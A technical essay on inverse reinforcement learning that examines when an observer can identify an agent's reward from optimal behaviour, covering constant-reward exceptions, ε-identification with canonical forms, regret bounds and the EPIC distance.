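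Ben can copy Ada, but Ada can't always copy Ben, because Ben may choose state 1 over state 4 and Ada may not. An optimal agent's choices can even prove that it is indifferent. Suppose it goes to state 2 rather than 1, 3 rather than 2, 4 rather than 3, and then 1 rather than 4. These choices imply R(2) ≥ R(1), R(3) ≥ R(2), R(4) ≥ R(3) and R(1) ≥ R(4), so all four rewards are equal. No choices can prove that an optimal agent has a preference, because an indifferent agent could make the same ones.

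### Which mistake to excuse

No algorithm can be right about both Ada and Ben, so a workable definition has to excuse a mistake about one of them. It is much better to excuse the mistake about Ben, because his reward is constant and he can copy an agent with any reward. An algorithm that had to be right about him whatever he did would have to return a constant reward after every possible record. It would then be wrong about every agent that has a preference, and a program that printed (0, 0, 0, 0) without looking at the data would do just as well. With an exception only for constant rewards, the definition still requires the algorithm to be right about every other class of reward.

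Practitioners make the same choice. The Gradient's introduction to the field lists the all-zero reward among the "silly" solutions and calls for a reward that separates desired from undesired policies. In Amin and Singh's simulated mazes, the program that selects a reward subtracts a penalty for large entries. Once the weight on this penalty reaches about 1, the program starts to return zero for every square. That is a failure by Amin and Singh's definition, because the simulated agents did value some squares. Amin and Singh kept the weight at 0.5 for their main results.

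A mistake about Ben is also harmless if the learned reward is used only to act on his behalf. He is indifferent to what a robot does, so he is no worse off by his own standard if it pursues (1, 2, 3, 4) for him. But a robot that wrongly took Ada to be indifferent might leave her in state 1 forever.

Because the output may be arbitrary when the reward is constant, a non-constant output is no evidence that the agent prefers anything. Amin and Singh's algorithm for an experimenter who can build any environment always gives one state the reward 0 and another the reward 1, so it would return a non-constant reward even for an agent that chose by tossing coins. A successful algorithm establishes what the agent's preferences are, provided that the agent has any. In a footnote, Amin and Singh remark that in practice one usually studies an agent that one already believes to have a non-trivial reward.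 That belief has to come from somewhere other than the algorithm.

They also defend the exception by writing that "the Algorithm is only allowed to behave arbitrarily if the agent behaves arbitrarily". Ben's behaviour is arbitrary in the sense that his reward puts no constraint on what he does, but it need not look arbitrary. He matches Ada move for move, and the algorithm outputs a detailed and entirely false account of his motives.

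The false account can do practical harm when someone adds another reward to it. A robot that learned (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) from Ben would turn down a bonus of half a point in state 1 to satisfy a preference Ben doesn't have.

### Why ordinary ties do no such harm

Ben can choose freely because his options are tied, but agents with preferences can also have ties. An agent with reward (1, 2, 2, 4) is indifferent between states 2 and 3, and it could go to state 3 every time, as Ada would. Its choices between those two states would then never distinguish it from Ada.

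Gambles do distinguish the two agents. Offer each agent a choice between state 3 and a gamble that leads to state 4 with probability p and to state 1 otherwise. The gamble is worth 1 + 3p to both. At p = 1/2 this is 2.5, so the agent with the tie has to gamble and Ada has to take state 3. As p rises, the agent with the tie switches to the gamble at p = 1/3, whether the alternative is state 3 or state 2. It may choose either option at exactly 1/3, but it must refuse the gamble just below that point and accept it just above. Adjusting p step by step, as in the previous section, therefore locates the values of both states without relying on how the agent breaks the tie between them.

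Ties for the best or worst state don't make the task harder. With the reward (1, 1, 3, 4), either state 1 or state 2 can serve as the bad outcome of the gamble, because both have reward 1. The experimenter needs only one state that is at least as good as all the others and one that is at least as bad.

Every state is worth 0 to Ben, so every gamble is too, whatever p is. He is indifferent at every value of p, whereas an agent that prefers one outcome of the gamble to the other is indifferent at no more than one. Ben can therefore switch at 1/3, at 2/3 or wherever the agent he is copying would switch.

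A general argument covers every pair of non-constant rewards. The previous section showed that two rewards that are not equivalent have different sets of optimal policies in some environment. Identification requires an environment in which the two rewards have no optimal policy in common, because different sets can overlap and the agent might always follow a policy from the overlap.

Take two non-constant rewards R and R' that are not equivalent. From each, subtract the average of its entries and then divide by its length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Call the resulting vectors u and u'. Both have length 1, and they differ, because if they were equal then R' would be a shifted and positively rescaled version of R. The inner product u·u' of two different vectors of length 1 is less than 1. So for v = u − u',

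v·u = 1 − u·u' > 0 and v·u' = u·u' − 1 < 0.

Because the entries of v sum to zero, adding a small multiple of v to the uniform distribution over states gives another probability distribution. We can then build an environment with two actions whose effects don't depend on the current state. The first action leads to a state drawn from the uniform distribution, and the second leads to a state drawn from the altered one. The altered distribution has a higher expected reward under R and a lower one under R'. An agent with reward R must therefore always choose the second action, while an agent with reward R' must always choose the first, so the two agents behave differently however ties are broken.

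The construction fails at the first step for a constant reward, because subtracting the average leaves the zero vector, which cannot be rescaled to length 1.

This result shows that the exception is less of an ad hoc repair than it looks. Consider a single requirement with no exceptions: in every environment E, any policy that is optimal for the output is also optimal for the true reward, or

OPT(E, R̂) ⊆ OPT(E, R).

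If R is constant, the right-hand side contains every policy, so any output passes. If R is not constant, a constant output fails because it makes even the worst policies optimal. A non-constant output outside [R] fails in the environment just constructed, so only members of [R] pass. This requirement is therefore equivalent to exact identification, including the exception for constant rewards.

The definition guarantees that anyone who acts on the learned reward R̂ alone will act optimally for the agent. It does not guarantee the reverse, that whatever is optimal for the agent is also optimal under R̂. Ben could still do almost anything next, so a prediction based on R̂ could easily be wrong.

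### Assumptions that remove the exception

The argument about Ada and Ben works only if Ben is free to copy her, and some assumptions about the agent or the experiment rule that out.

Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability. They call such a policy *maximally supportive* and prove that, in a given environment, it reveals exactly as much about the reward as the complete set of optimal policies. Under this assumption, one experiment is enough to show that Ben's reward is constant. The four states form a ring, and the agent can either stay where it is or step to the next state. Ben does both in every state, whereas Ada never steps from state 4 to state 1. If an agent does both in every state, staying and stepping are equally good in each. Stepping from state 1 to state 2 is worth the same as staying in state 2, so the two states have the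 same value, and the same is true around the rest of the ring. Because all the states have equal values and staying is optimal in each, their rewards must also be equal.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that no weaker assumption of this kind is enough in a single environment. Of all the rules by which an optimal agent might show some of its optimal actions, only the rule of showing all of them lets an observer recover the set of optimal policies. If the train alone is best, the commuter from the previous section can show only the train. A commuter who likes the train and the bus equally must show both, since showing just one would look the same as a strict preference for it. Likewise, a commuter who likes all three options equally must show all three.

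The number of observations needed to detect that an agent is indifferent depends on how it chooses between equally good actions. Skalse and Abate think it natural to assume that an optimal agent takes its optimal actions with equal probability. If two actions are tied, the chance of seeing only one of them in ten visits to a state is then 1 in 512. If we assume only that each optimal action has a positive probability, the agent may take one so rarely that no fixed number of visits is enough to reveal the tie reliably. An agent whose choices are noisy, as in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), also reveals its indifference, because it takes all actions with equal probability when the reward is constant.

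Real agents may not randomize at all between equally good actions. A mouse that doesn't care where it goes might turn left every time out of habit. Skalse and Abate suggest that it is usually satisfactory to assume the agent has some fixed method of breaking ties, which the observer need not know. That doesn't help with the constant reward, because "do what Ada would do" is itself a fixed method of breaking ties.

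A more specific assumption about habit does help if the experimenter can change the environment. Suppose an indifferent mouse always turns the same way, though the experimenter doesn't know which way. The experimenter lets it choose between two places and then swaps them. An indifferent mouse turns the same way again and ends up in the other place, while a mouse with a preference changes direction to reach the place it likes. Repeating the swap for enough pairs of places shows whether the reward is constant. But the assumption could be false. For example, an indifferent mouse that returned to familiar smells would seem to have a preference.

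If the person maximises a private reward R plus a known task reward T, the exception for constant rewards is unnecessary, even without an assumption about ties. Ben then maximises the task reward, and can no longer copy Ada without losing some of that reward. So the identification theorem of Amin and colleagues makes no exception for constant private rewards.

The proof uses a single environment. In one state, the reference, the private reward R and the task reward T are both fixed at 0. In every other state s, the person can stay or move permanently to the reference state. Staying shows that R(s) + T(s) ≥ 0, and leaving shows that R(s) + T(s) ≤ 0. For example, with state 1 as the reference, Ada's private reward is (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) in suitable units. If the task reward in state 4 is −1/2, she stays there and Ben leaves. With each new task, the observer can choose T(s) to halve the range of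 possible values of R(s) in all states at once. If private rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks determine each of them to within 0.01.

For Ben, this search approaches 0 in every state. Seven tasks aren't enough to distinguish him from someone with very weak preferences, but they rule out any private reward larger than about 0.02 in magnitude.

This method can still distinguish Ada from Ben if the person puts an unknown positive weight on the task reward, although the scale of R is then undetermined. Ben follows every task, however small the bonus, while Ada ignores a bonus that is small enough. The method fails only if Ben doesn't care about the task either.

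### Other rules for an indifferent agent

If none of these assumptions is credible, an experimenter might still want a stricter rule for indifferent agents than one that accepts any output.

The algorithm can be improved by having it return a constant reward whenever no other reward fits the data, as with the agent that went round in a circle from state 1 to state 4 and back. This rule never causes a mistake about an agent with a preference, because such an agent can never produce data like that. Exact identification permits the rule but does not require it. The rule correctly identifies indifferent agents that choose inconsistently, but not an indifferent agent that copies Ada.

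Having the algorithm abstain whenever it cannot rule out a constant reward is less attractive. No data ever rule out a constant reward, so the algorithm would almost always abstain, answering only when the reward had to be constant. This would prevent false statements about an optimal agent, but the algorithm would never identify anyone's preferences.

The algorithm could also return two candidates, R̂ and the zero reward. If it meets the definition of exact identification, the true reward is always equivalent to one of the two. The zero reward is returned whatever the data, so it gives no information about the particular agent, but it does remind a psychologist that the experiments have not ruled it out. Someone who has to act can use R̂, because a policy that is optimal for R̂ is optimal under both candidates. This is no longer true when another reward is added, as with the robot and its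 half-point bonus, and the user then has to decide which candidate to believe. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) starts from the whole feasible set, which contains many more candidates.

A probability that the agent is indifferent would be more useful than a list of candidates, but calculating it requires knowing how indifferent agents behave. Suppose half of all agents have a constant reward, and the rest are equally likely to prefer state 1 or state 4. One agent chooses state 4 over state 1 ten times in a row. If indifferent agents toss a coin each time, the probability that this one is indifferent falls from 1/2 to 1/513. If they toss a coin once and then stick with the result, the probability stays at 1/2. Both behaviors are optimal for an agent with a constant reward, so the experimenter can't use the assumption of optimality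 to choose between the two calculations.

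## What does approximate success require?

With three or more states, no algorithm can meet the definition of exact identification after finitely many experiments, unless the observer already knows a good deal about the reward. This is because there are more possible rewards than possible answers. The constant reward does not cause the problem, since the definition makes an exception for it.

### More rewards than answers

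An agent with two actions and four states has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies, so one experiment has at most 16 possible results. Each later environment depends only on the results so far, so there are at most 16² = 256 possible records after two experiments and 4,096 after three. With more states or actions, these numbers are larger but still finite. We could therefore put all possible records in one endless list, shortest first. An algorithm that always stops gives one answer per record, so its possible answers can be listed too.

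There are too many possible rewards to fit in a list. With three states, every number x between 0 and 1 gives a canonical form (0, x, 1), and no two of these are equivalent. The algorithm's possible answers do fit in a list, and any list misses almost every x, so for almost every x no record leads the algorithm to the right answer. Letting the algorithm toss coins does not help, because for any fixed sequence of tosses its possible answers still fit in a list, and a number x picked uniformly at random has probability zero of being on it.

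The two-state case is an exception because the only non-constant canonical forms are (0, 1) and (1, 0). If one action leads to state 1 and the other to state 2, the agent's choice shows which form is correct, so a single experiment is enough.

The counting argument can also fail if the observer has prior knowledge of the reward. Amin and Singh note that rewards often come from a discrete set, for example when each state is worth 0 or 1. In their simulated mazes, one of 100 squares is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing, which leaves about 7 billion possible rewards. An observer who knew this much would have a finite list of candidates, so the argument would no longer rule out an exact answer.

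The argument also assumes that each state's observed choice is one of finitely many actions. A noisy agent instead chooses each action with some probability, which can be any value between 0 and 1. Cao and colleagues prove that for one kind of noisy agent, knowing these probabilities exactly in two suitable environments determines the reward up to an added constant. However, no finite number of observations can provide the exact probabilities.

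*Preference Identification* (2018), a paper on choice experiments in economics, argues that an estimate can fit a very large number of choices and still be far from the person's preference, even when an infinite series of choices would determine that preference completely. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) gives conditions under which the estimates converge to the true preference as the number of choices grows. But convergence alone does not establish how close the estimate is after twenty mazes, which an experimenter who has to stop there needs to know.

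### The definition

Amin and Singh therefore relax their definition. An algorithm *ε-identifies* the reward if, for every non-constant reward R, it outputs a reward R̂ such that

|can(R)(s) − can(R̂)(s)| ≤ ε for every state s.

The error of an output R̂ is the *sup norm* of can(R) − can(R̂), which is the largest absolute difference between can(R) and can(R̂). Setting the tolerance ε to 0 gives exact identification. If R is constant, any output still counts as a success.

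A finite list of answers is enough for approximate success. With three states, the canonical forms of non-constant rewards make up a closed loop with six straight edges. The loop runs from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1), then to (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and back to the start. Sixty answers spaced evenly along it come within 0.05 of every point on the loop.

Suppose the true reward is (1, 2, 3, 4). One algorithm returns (1, 1, 3, 4) and another returns (0, 3, 6, 10).

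| | Reward | Canonical form | Largest difference from the true form |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) | 0 |
| First output | (1, 1, 3, 4) | (0, 0, 2/3, 1) | 1/3 |
| Second output | (0, 3, 6, 10) | (0, 0.3, 0.6, 1) | 1/15 |

With ε = 0.1, the second output passes and the first fails. Comparing the raw numbers would have favoured the first, which is never more than 1 away from the true reward, while the second is 6 away in state 4. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring how far apart two rewards are, gives a more extreme example of the problem with raw distances. If we multiply R and −R by the same tiny positive number, the results are almost identical as vectors, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

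Amin and Singh nevertheless report raw errors for their own maze tests. These can be converted to errors in the sense of Definition 3, which is used here. If the raw error is at most e in every state and the true rewards span a range of ρ, the canonical forms differ by at most 2e/ρ. The factor is 2 because an error can move a state up by e while moving the ends of the scale down by e. After 25 mazes, Amin and Singh's best method had an average raw error of 0.27. The true rewards ran from 0 to 10, so the average error under Definition 3 was at most about 0.054.

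### How small ε has to be

Canonical forms have entries between 0 and 1, so the error is at most 1. Every algorithm therefore satisfies the definition at ε = 1, including one that always returns (0, 0, 0, 0) and one that returns (4, 3, 2, 1) for an agent with reward (1, 2, 3, 4).

Any ε below 1 forces the algorithm to use the data. An algorithm that ignores the data outputs the same reward for every agent. If that reward is constant across states, its canonical form is all zeros, so its error is exactly 1 for every non-constant true reward, whose canonical form has a 1 somewhere. If the output is not constant, its canonical form gives some state 0 and another state 1, and the error is 1 for any agent whose true reward reverses these values. Outputting 1/2 for every state does not reduce the error, because the canonical form of that output is also the zero vector.

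At ε = 1/2, the algorithm only needs to find one best state and one worst state and assign 1/2 to all the others. For smaller ε, it has to learn how good the states in between are. Each state's value can be off by at most ε, so the output ranks two states correctly whenever their canonical rewards differ by more than 2ε. For (1, 2, 3, 4), adjacent canonical rewards differ by 1/3, so any ε below 1/6 guarantees the correct order for all four states.

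Canonical rewards are indifference probabilities for gambles. If the true reward and the output agree on a best and a worst state, an algorithm with ε = 0.05 gets each probability right to within five percentage points.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use the sup norm, for estimates of the whole feasible set. Their rewards lie between −1 and 1, so they consider only values of ε between 0 and 2. They also allow their algorithm to fail with some small probability, because it has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples, which may be unrepresentative. Amin and Singh don't allow for failure, since their observer knows the environment and can see the agent's whole policy.

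### Weak preferences count in full

Amin and Singh do not discuss how their measure behaves in unusual cases, but its behavior follows from their formula. Suppose one agent has reward (δ, 0, 0) and another has reward (0, δ, 0), where δ is a tiny positive number. The reward vectors are only δ apart, but their canonical forms, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), are 1 apart, the greatest distance possible. An algorithm that confuses these agents therefore has the maximum error, however small δ is. The exception for constant rewards, which accepts any answer, applies only when δ = 0.

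Ways of rescaling other than Amin and Singh's also produce this jump. Any measure that ignores the unit of reward must give δR and δR' the same distance for every positive δ. If that distance is positive, it cannot shrink to zero as both rewards approach the zero vector. The measures of Skalse and colleagues have the same jump because they remove irrelevant differences from each reward, then divide the result by its size unless it is zero.

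*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) only partly corrects for the unit of reward. It divides the difference between two rewards by the largest absolute entry in either. In a one-step problem, R and 2R are then 1/2 apart, although they express the same preferences. The rewards (δ, 0, 0) and (0, δ, 0) are still 1 apart. The paper uses this division to handle rewards of unlimited size, but the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route) then holds only in a weakened form.

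The jump is reasonable for an optimal agent. An agent with reward (δ, 0, 0) goes to state 1 every time it can, exactly as an agent with reward (1, 0, 0) does, so the evidence is equally good in both cases. To excuse an algorithm for missing "weak" preferences, we would have to say what they are weak compared with, and an optimal agent's behaviour gives us no unit for that comparison. If an agent's choices are noisy, however, a weak preference has little effect on its behaviour.

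Subtracting the minimum before rescaling also avoids a problem that *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) describes. Suppose an economist fixes the scale by requiring the vector of utilities to have length 1, but leaves the added constant free. The vector (0.4985, 0.4995, 0.5005, 0.5015) has length 1 and expresses the same preferences as (1, 2, 3, 4). By shrinking the gaps further, the economist can produce a series of estimates that all fit the person's choices perfectly but converge to (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which represents complete indifference. Every estimate in the series has the canonical form (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), so they are all identical by Amin and Singh's measure. *Recovering utility* likewise fixes the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. Its outcomes are sums of money, so the worst and best are known in advance, whereas Amin and Singh's algorithm has to infer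 them from the agent's behaviour.

### One extreme state sets the scale

Because we divide by the range, one very good or very bad state can make all other differences look negligible. Suppose state 1 is a serious car accident and the other three states are ordinary places to spend an afternoon, with rewards (−1000, 0, 1, 2). The range is 1,002, and the canonical form is about (0, 0.998, 0.999, 1). An algorithm that returned (−1000, 2, 1, 0) would reverse the driver's preferences among the three places, but its error would be 2/1002, or just under 0.002. To be sure of the right order, the observer needs ε below about 0.0005.

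Amin and Singh's mazes have a milder version of this problem. One square has a reward of 10 and five have a reward of 1, so the canonical rewards are 1 and 0.1. A program that found the large reward and reported zero everywhere else would have a canonical error of 0.1. It would therefore meet an accuracy of ε = 0.1 without finding any of the five smaller rewards, although finding them was part of the stated goal. Its raw error would be 1, only slightly worse than the average of 0.97 that the better of the two methods that chose mazes at random had after 25 rounds.

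One defence of this scale is based on the agent's own choices. The driver would choose the worst afternoon over the best one if the best carried a risk of accident greater than 2 in 1,002. If driving to a pleasant place carries such risks, a mistake about which place is more pleasant is small compared with a mistake about accidents. Definition 3 covers every environment on the given states, including those where each trip has some chance of ending in state 1.

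An observer who only wants to predict where the driver will spend a safe afternoon should leave the accident out of the set of states, because including it gives a poor scale for that purpose. On the remaining three states, the true canonical form is (0, 1/2, 1) and the output's is (1, 1/2, 0), so the error rises from 0.002 to 1. Saying that an algorithm achieves a certain ε therefore means little unless the reader also knows which states it covers.

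When the environment is known, Skalse and colleagues can adjust the scale automatically, for example by dividing by the difference in value between the best and worst policies in that environment. If no policy can lead to the accident, its reward has no effect on the scale. If some policy can, the accident counts in proportion to how often that policy leads to it. The resulting distance applies only to that environment, whereas Amin and Singh wanted a single verdict that holds for all environments.

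### The worst state or the average state

The sup norm measures an output's largest error in any state, and averaging the errors over states can rank two outputs in the opposite order. If the true reward is (1, 2, 3, 4) and every reward is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the output (1, 1, 3, 4) is wrong by 1/3 in state 2 and right everywhere else, so its average error is 1/12, or about 0.083. The output (0, 8, 7, 15) is wrong by 0.2 in both state 2 and state 3, so its average error is 0.1. Only the second output passes a threshold of 0.25 on the largest error, and only the first passes a threshold of 0.09 on the average error.

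With d states, the largest error is at least the average error and at most d times the average. An algorithm that can make one of them as small as we like can therefore do the same for the other. The difference still matters in a maze of 100 squares, where an output that is wrong by 0.5 about one square and right about the others has an average error of only 0.005.

Experiments by Skalse and colleagues suggest that the choice of norm also matters in practice. They tested how well 223 measures predict the value an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards. With their own method of removing irrelevant differences, switching from Euclidean distance to the sum of absolute differences raised the correlation from 0.856 to 0.873. With the older method from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, switching from Euclidean distance to a version of the sup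 norm lowered it from 0.778 to 0.052. These rewards depended on transitions, and a likely reason for the drop is that the sup norm gave full weight to transitions that could never happen.

Amin and Singh have good reason to judge an algorithm by the state whose reward it estimates worst. Their criterion is meant for an observer who may face any environment next, and some environments make the agent choose repeatedly between that state and something else. An algorithm judged by its average error could neglect that state, even though the agent's choices there depend on its reward.

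That reason weakens when some states are almost unreachable. Metelli and colleagues note that a learner that can only follow trajectories may never see such a state often enough to bound the sup-norm error. They suggest measuring the expected error along a trajectory instead, under the policy that makes it largest. If every policy reaches a state with probability at most 1 in 1,000, an error of 0.5 there adds at most 0.0005 at any one step. Lazzati and colleagues, who study learning from data already collected, weight each error by how often its state and action occur in the data, and keep the sup norm for actions the data never cover. They prove that their sup-norm distance is at most 1/p times this weighted distance, where p is the probability of the rarest state and action that the data cover. The bound therefore allows the largest gap between the two distances when the data include very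 rare states and actions.

### Fixing one state at zero

Amin and colleagues, whose observer gets the unit from known task rewards, only fix a reference state at 0 and do not rescale by the range. They require the output to be within ε of the true reward in every other state. The table compares this rule with the two based on canonical forms, with state 4 as the reference. (Amin and colleagues also choose the unit so that no private reward exceeds 1 in size, which the table ignores to keep the numbers readable.)

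| True reward | Output | Canonical forms, largest error | Canonical forms, average error | State 4 set to 0, largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | (1, 1, 3, 4) | 0.333 | 0.083 | 1 |
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | (0, 8, 7, 15) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 12 |
| (−1000, 0, 1, 2) | (−1000, 2, 1, 0) | 0.002 | 0.001 | 4 |
| (0.01, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.01, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

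The reference-state rule reverses the results for the first row and the last two. An output in the wrong unit is perfect by the canonical forms but not by the reference-state rule. The accident no longer hides the driver's other preferences, because an error of 4 is large compared with a task worth 1. An error about a preference of size 0.01 now counts as small, and it hardly matters to anyone pursuing a task worth 1. The jump at constant rewards also disappears.

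Without task rewards, an observer of an optimal agent has no unit for measuring error, so an error of 4 or 0.01 has no meaning by itself. The observer has to set the scale using the agent's best and worst states.

The choice of reference state also changes the error, by at most a factor of 2. With state 1 as the reference, the error in the fourth row is 2 instead of 4. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids choosing a reference by taking the smallest distance over all equivalent versions of the rewards. If equivalent rewards can differ only by an added constant, and the distance is Euclidean, this means subtracting the average error from the error in each state, which treats all states the same.

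## Does a reward that is close in norm lead to good behaviour?

An algorithm that satisfies Definition 3 may misjudge the reward of any state by up to ε, so someone who acts on its output will sometimes choose badly. When ε is small, the loss per step is always small compared with the range of the true reward, but in some environments it can be everything the agent could have gained.

### The basic guarantee

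Let C be can(R), the canonical form of the true reward, and let Ĉ be can(R̂), the canonical form of the learned one. Suppose they differ by at most ε in every state. Write J_C(π) for the expected discounted reward of policy π under C, and J_Ĉ(π) for the same sum under Ĉ. At each step the two rewards differ by at most ε, so for every policy

|J_C(π) − J_Ĉ(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

Let π* be optimal for the true reward and π̂ optimal for the learned one. The *regret* of π̂ is the value that the agent loses, by the true reward, when it follows π̂ in place of π*. It splits into three parts:

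J_C(π*) − J_C(π̂) = [J_C(π*) − J_Ĉ(π*)] + [J_Ĉ(π*) − J_Ĉ(π̂)] + [J_Ĉ(π̂) − J_C(π̂)].

The outer brackets are each at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle one is never positive, because no policy beats π̂ under Ĉ, so the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Skalse and colleagues prove both steps as lemmas for a more general theorem. The argument does not depend on the transition probabilities, so the bound holds in every environment.

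The loss is measured in ranges, where one range is the gap in true reward between the best and worst states. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 ranges. For an agent with reward (1, 2, 3, 4), whose range is 3, that is 0.6 points in total. The largest possible gain, from spending every step in the best state instead of the worst, is 1/(1 − γ) = 10 ranges, so the loss is at most 2 per cent of that. With γ = 0.99, the limit on the loss rises to 2 ranges and the largest possible gain rises to 100, so the share stays at 2 per cent.

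The limit can't be lowered in general. Suppose the true reward is C = (0, 1, 0.52, 0.50), the learned reward is Ĉ = (0, 1, 0.51, 0.51), and the agent must settle permanently in state 3 or state 4. The two states are equal under Ĉ, so settling in state 4 is optimal under the learned reward. But it loses 0.02 per step under the true reward, or 0.2 in total when γ = 0.9, which is exactly the limit. At ε = 1/2 the limit reaches 1/(1 − γ), which no loss can exceed anyway, so the guarantee is empty.

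The same argument applies to a robot that optimises the learned reward imperfectly. If its policy falls short of the best by δ under Ĉ, the middle bracket is at most δ, and the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) + δ. If the true reward is constant, the regret is zero whatever the output.

Conversely, an error of ε in any state s causes a loss of at least ε/2 per step in some environment. Suppose C and Ĉ agree on a best state and a worst state. Let the agent choose between s and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability Ĉ(s) and to the worst otherwise. The two options tie under Ĉ but differ by ε under C, so a policy that is optimal for the learned reward can lose ε at every step.

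If C and Ĉ have different best states, a choice between those two states causes a loss, and the same is true of their worst states. Let x be the larger of these two losses per step. A gamble between the best and worst states according to Ĉ still causes a loss of at least ε − x, and either x or ε − x is at least ε/2. (If the output is constant, ε is 1, and the agent may settle in its worst state.) The largest loss per step over all environments therefore lies between ε/2 and 2ε. The norm Amin and Singh chose suits an observer who cares about losses in units of the reward's range and who may face any environment.

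### When little is at stake

Now suppose R = (0, 1, 0.50, 0.51) and R̂ = (0, 1, 0.51, 0.50). Both are already in canonical form, and ε is 0.01. The agent can reach only states 3 and 4 and has to settle in one of them. With γ = 0.9, settling in state 4 is worth 5.1 under R and settling in state 3 is worth 5.0. An agent that optimises R̂ makes the worst available choice, state 3, but its loss of 0.1 times the range of R is well within the guarantee.

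The two verdicts use different denominators:

- *range-relative regret* is the loss divided by max R − min R, the range of the reward over all states;
- *environment-relative regret* is the loss divided by the difference in value between the best and worst policies in that environment.

In the example the range-relative regret is 0.1 and the environment-relative regret is 1, its maximum.

Environment-relative regret can't support an approximate criterion that covers all environments. For any two non-constant, non-equivalent rewards, there is a two-action environment where, in every state, one action is strictly better under the first reward and the other is strictly better under the second. The optimal policy for the learned reward is then the worst possible policy for the true one. So unless the output is exactly right, the regret reaches 1 in some environment, however small ε is. Requiring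 it to stay below one half in every environment therefore amounts to requiring exact identification, which no algorithm can generally achieve in finitely many experiments.

Skalse and colleagues nevertheless prefer the environment-relative kind. They argue that a loss should be judged against how much reward the agent could have had, and that losing nearly all of a small amount should count as a large loss. This is convincing if the agent will only ever choose between states 3 and 4, but less so if states 1 and 2 may become available later. By the agent's own reward, a 2 per cent chance of getting state 2 instead of state 3 would make up for the entire mistake.

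### Why not measure the loss directly?

An engineer could avoid norms by training a policy on the learned reward and scoring it with the true one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* calls this the rollout method and gives two reasons to distrust it. A poor score may result from the training rather than the reward. And a reward that leads to a good score in one environment may lead to a poor one in another, as with the commuter on the day of a train strike.

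Loss also has the drawback that averaging two estimates with zero loss can give an estimate with positive loss. Suppose a person's reward for three options is (1, 1, 0). The estimate (3, 0, 2) recommends the first option and (0, 3, 2) recommends the second, so neither causes any loss. Their average, (1.5, 1.5, 2), recommends the third option, the only bad one. This cannot happen with a norm, because the average of two estimates within ε of the true reward is also within ε of it.

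This difference matters when an algorithm revises its estimate every round but must return a single reward at the end. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that such an algorithm can return a single reward without losing accuracy when the distance is convex, as most are. For what the paper calls the best-response distance, its guarantee for a single reward is worse by a factor equal to the number of actions. Such a factor can arise because, among the three options, the one that the estimates recommend most often is recommended in at least a third of the rounds, so its loss is at most three times the average loss.

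### EPIC and the price of an average

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proposes a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Like Amin and Singh's measure, it first puts each reward in a standard form and then compares the results. It is for rewards that depend on the transition, so the standard form has to remove potential shaping:

C_EPIC(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

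S and S' are states and A is an action, drawn independently from distributions the observer chooses. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises the average that follows it by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. A change in the potential of s' cancels in the same way. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms, over a chosen *coverage distribution* of transitions, and sets the distance to √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

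Amin and Singh's rewards depend only on the state where the agent arrives, so the averages largely cancel and the standard form is R(s') minus the mean reward. EPIC then measures how well the two lists of state rewards correlate. If every state has equal weight, the distance between (0, 1, 0.50, 0.51) and (0, 1, 0.51, 0.50) is about 0.01.

EPIC has its own regret guarantee. The policy that is optimal for the learned reward loses at most

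16K‖R‖₂ · D_EPIC(R, R̂)/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. The factor K is needed because correlation averages over transitions. If the coverage distribution rarely includes a transition that an optimal policy makes all the time, a large error there hardly affects the average, and K has to be large to compensate.

These constants make the guarantee weak. With four states, two actions and uniform coverage, K can be as large as 32. For the two rewards above and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 31 ranges, although no policy can lose more than 10. The theorem proves that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but in this example the limit drops below 10 ranges only once the distance is below about 0.003.

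The problem with averages also occurs in practice. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* tests a reward called Mirage in a maze where the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Coverage distribution | EPIC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| random movement | 0.017 |
| an expert's routes | 0.00005 |
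| a mixture of the two | 0.397 |

Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average under the true reward, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward itself. Despite these poor scores, the distance between Mirage and the true reward was small when measured using random movement, which seldom reached the spot, or the expert, which had no reason to go there. Only the mixture, which got round the wall and then strayed from the goal, revealed the error.

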